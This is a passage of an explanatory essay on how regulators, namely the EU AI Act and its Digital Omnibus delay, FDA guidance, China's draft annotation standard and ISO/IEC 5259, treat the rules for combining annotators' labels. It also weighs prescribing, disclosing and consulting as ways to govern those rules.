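Article 10 doesn't apply yet. Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' summary of the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

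The delay happened mainly because the harmonised standards weren't ready, according to the law firm Cooley. European standards organisations write these at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also explains that the EU wanted companies to have the standards before the duties begin. Any detailed instructions on combining labels are therefore more likely to appear in a technical standard than in the Act.

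The Omnibus also affects jury composition and minority weighting, because both require personal information about annotators. A new Article 4a lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. Developers must first establish that other data, including anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They can't share the sensitive data with anyone else and must delete it after correcting the bias. A developer who relied on this article to give group B extra weight might therefore be unable to let outsiders check the calculation or let a later assembly change it. Annotators' explicit consent could provide another legal basis.

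### An arbitrator in China and guidance from ISO

China has come closest to prescribing a method. Its national standard on annotating data for generative AI, GB/T 45674, became final in April 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the 2024 draft. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) notes that no full text of the final version had appeared publicly by October 2025. The final rules may differ from the draft.

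Under the draft, a reviewer checks the annotators' work and sends any inconsistent or disputed labels to an "annotation arbitrator", who makes the final decision and records it. Nobody can fill more than one of these roles in the same task. The draft gives no formula for the decision, so if ten annotators split six to four, the arbitrator could side with either group. It also does not provide for soft labels when annotators disagree.

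It is more exact about quantities. At least 30% of the data used for fine-tuning, a late stage of training, should concern safety. At least one reviewer must approve each safety item, and if more than 5% of the safety items break the rules, the company must discard the whole batch. This penalty gives companies good reason to choose annotators and arbitrators who interpret the rules strictly.

The draft also requires records of corrections, including the original label, the new one and who gave each. An inspector could use these to see whose judgements the company overruled. These records are more than many Western dataset makers keep, although the draft doesn't require the company to publish them.

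ISO/IEC 5259 is an international series of standards on data quality for AI. VDE describes it as operational guidance on data governance, which suggests it covers procedures and doesn't specify how to count annotators' answers. ISO sells its standards, so an annotator or community group would have to pay to confirm this.

| Document | Status | Does it fix an aggregation rule? | What must developers document? |
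|---|---|---|---|
| FDA detection guidance | Final, not binding | No | How they combined readings (recommended) |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft, not binding | No | How they resolved and measured disagreement (recommended) |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 and Annex IV | Law, with duties from December 2027 | No | Labelling procedures |
| Chinese annotation standard, 2024 draft | Final version issued in 2025 | Partly: an arbitrator decides | Reviews, corrections and arbitration decisions |
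| ISO/IEC 5259 | Voluntary | Apparently not | Guidance on data governance |

### Prescribing, disclosing and consulting

A regulator that wanted more control over label aggregation rules could prescribe a rule, require companies to disclose the rule they use, or require them to follow a process such as consultation before choosing one.

Prescribing a rule has the most predictable effect. If a regulator ordered platforms to give each group equal weight, every platform would label the ten annotators' comment "toxic", and inspectors could check this by recalculating labels from the stored answers. But the same formula would remove group A's protection from the insult that only its members recognised. A regulator could avoid some of these mistakes by prescribing only limits, as an assembly might, and leaving the formula to developers.

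Disclosure is less burdensome and leaves room for different rules in different settings. It would also fix a problem in the earlier survey's dataset papers, nearly half of which reported their method unclearly or not at all. But the public would learn very little from a sentence such as "We used majority vote." In the example of the 200 scans, the table of results under all three rules is more informative. Regulators could require a similar table showing how many labels would change under each of several rules and which groups the affected comments concern. Developers would have to keep every annotator's answer to fill it in.

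A company could comply with a disclosure requirement and still use a rule that most people dislike. Disclosure helps only if customers, journalists or lawmakers can act on it. For large platforms, disclosure alone is rather weak, because someone whose post a platform removes may have nowhere else to reach the same audience.

A process requirement lets a regulator insist that affected people have a say without deciding the answer for them. For example, it could require a company to consult the groups that its classifier most often concerns, or to convene an assembly. The risk is that the company stays at level 1 of Ovadya and colleagues' scale, where it listens to people and then does what it had already planned. Requiring the company to answer the main objections in writing would make this harder, and requiring the regulator to approve the final rule would make it harder still.

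Requiring disclosure is reasonable for any system whose labels affect people who can't avoid it, because disclosure costs little once developers store individual answers. Requiring consultation costs enough that it makes sense mainly for large platforms and widely used hiring tools. There is little basis yet for prescribing a full aggregation formula, since nobody has compared aggregation rules across many deployed systems. Disclosures would help provide that evidence.

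### Who comments and who drafts

FDA guidance usually starts as a draft. The agency announces it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and anyone can send comments online or by post. The 2025 draft on AI devices allowed 90 days for comments. Officials then consider the comments and decide what to change. They don't count comments as votes, so one well-informed comment can matter more than a hundred identical ones. People can also comment on finished guidance at any time, but the FDA warns that it may not act on these comments until it next revises the document.

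A recent consultation shows who takes part. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, and it received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists. One was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, drew on the views of device makers, AI developers and healthcare systems, and on a roundtable it had held in July for more than fifty leaders from government, industry and healthcare, including FDA representatives.

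The Chamber's discussion with FDA officials three months earlier was not improper, and the Chamber asked the FDA to put patient safety and clinicians' oversight at the centre of the rules. But a patient who also submitted a comment is unlikely to have had such a discussion. Anyone can comment, but the people who do are those who know about the consultation and have time to respond. A consultation on label rules would probably draw AI companies, advocacy groups and researchers, but few annotators.

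Standards committees are harder for outsiders to join. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose working groups draft the standards. Experts generally join through their national standards body and need an employer or funder willing to support years of meetings, which is easier for a large company than for a charity. Not all of them come from industry. Davenport, who writes about Article 10 of the Act in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* as convenor of one of these working groups, works at the University of Bath.

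China's national computer emergency response centre, an electronics standards institute and a research laboratory drafted the country's annotation standard. The authorities published the draft for feedback, but the adopted version is harder to find, so outsiders can't easily tell what the feedback changed.

### Whether a regulator should choose the rule

Regulators have several advantages over an assembly or a company's own consultation. They employ specialists who can predict what a formula will do, and they have the power to enforce it. For example, a company can't sell a device that needs FDA clearance without going through the agency's review. Regulators can also inspect individual annotators' answers and backgrounds in confidence, which would catch a packed jury without exposing the jurors to the public.

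Regulators also answer indirectly to elected politicians, who can overrule them, though few people vote on the basis of data annotation. In the Omnibus, for example, the Commission proposed loosening the limits on using sensitive data to correct bias. It also proposed that developers no longer have to register systems they judge to fall outside the high-risk category. Cooley reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected both changes.

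Accountability of this kind depends on the political system, and a regulator with strong powers over label rules can suppress a minority's view as easily as protect it. CSET points out that "safety" in the Chinese standard includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule. Under the draft, labelling such criticism harmless is an error that the arbitrator can correct. The 5% limit then makes compliance with a political requirement a measure of data quality.

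Democratic regulators can also make a value choice look technical, usually without meaning to. If they require labels to be "free of errors", someone has to decide whether group B's three objections are errors. A standards committee might respond by recommending an agreement score of at least 80%, which developers could reach by dismissing the annotators who dissent. Nobody would have voted to ignore group B, and the people affected would have to read a technical standard to find out why it happened.

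Companies can also capture a regulator, gradually persuading it to share their view. They have more expertise and money than their critics, and they often hold the data. In the dioxin case, for example, the paper industry requested the new tumour count that preceded Maine's looser limits. Regulators could reduce the risk of capture for label rules by paying annotators and targeted groups to take part, and by publishing the individual labels behind any technical advice they rely on, with identifying details removed.

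Slow revision may be the hardest weakness to fix. The FDA published its draft guidance on detection software in October 2009 and the final version in July 2012. Its January 2025 draft on AI devices could take just as long to finalize, and a developer might replace its classifier several times in that period. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the AI guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. An earlier FDA list had put it in a lower tier.

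A regulator could work faster by separating aims from means, as Christiano does, since aims may last for years while formulas need updating. It could consult an assembly or the public about the aims, write the answer into a binding rule, and let its specialists revise the formula for each new model, as long as they publish which labels each revision changes.
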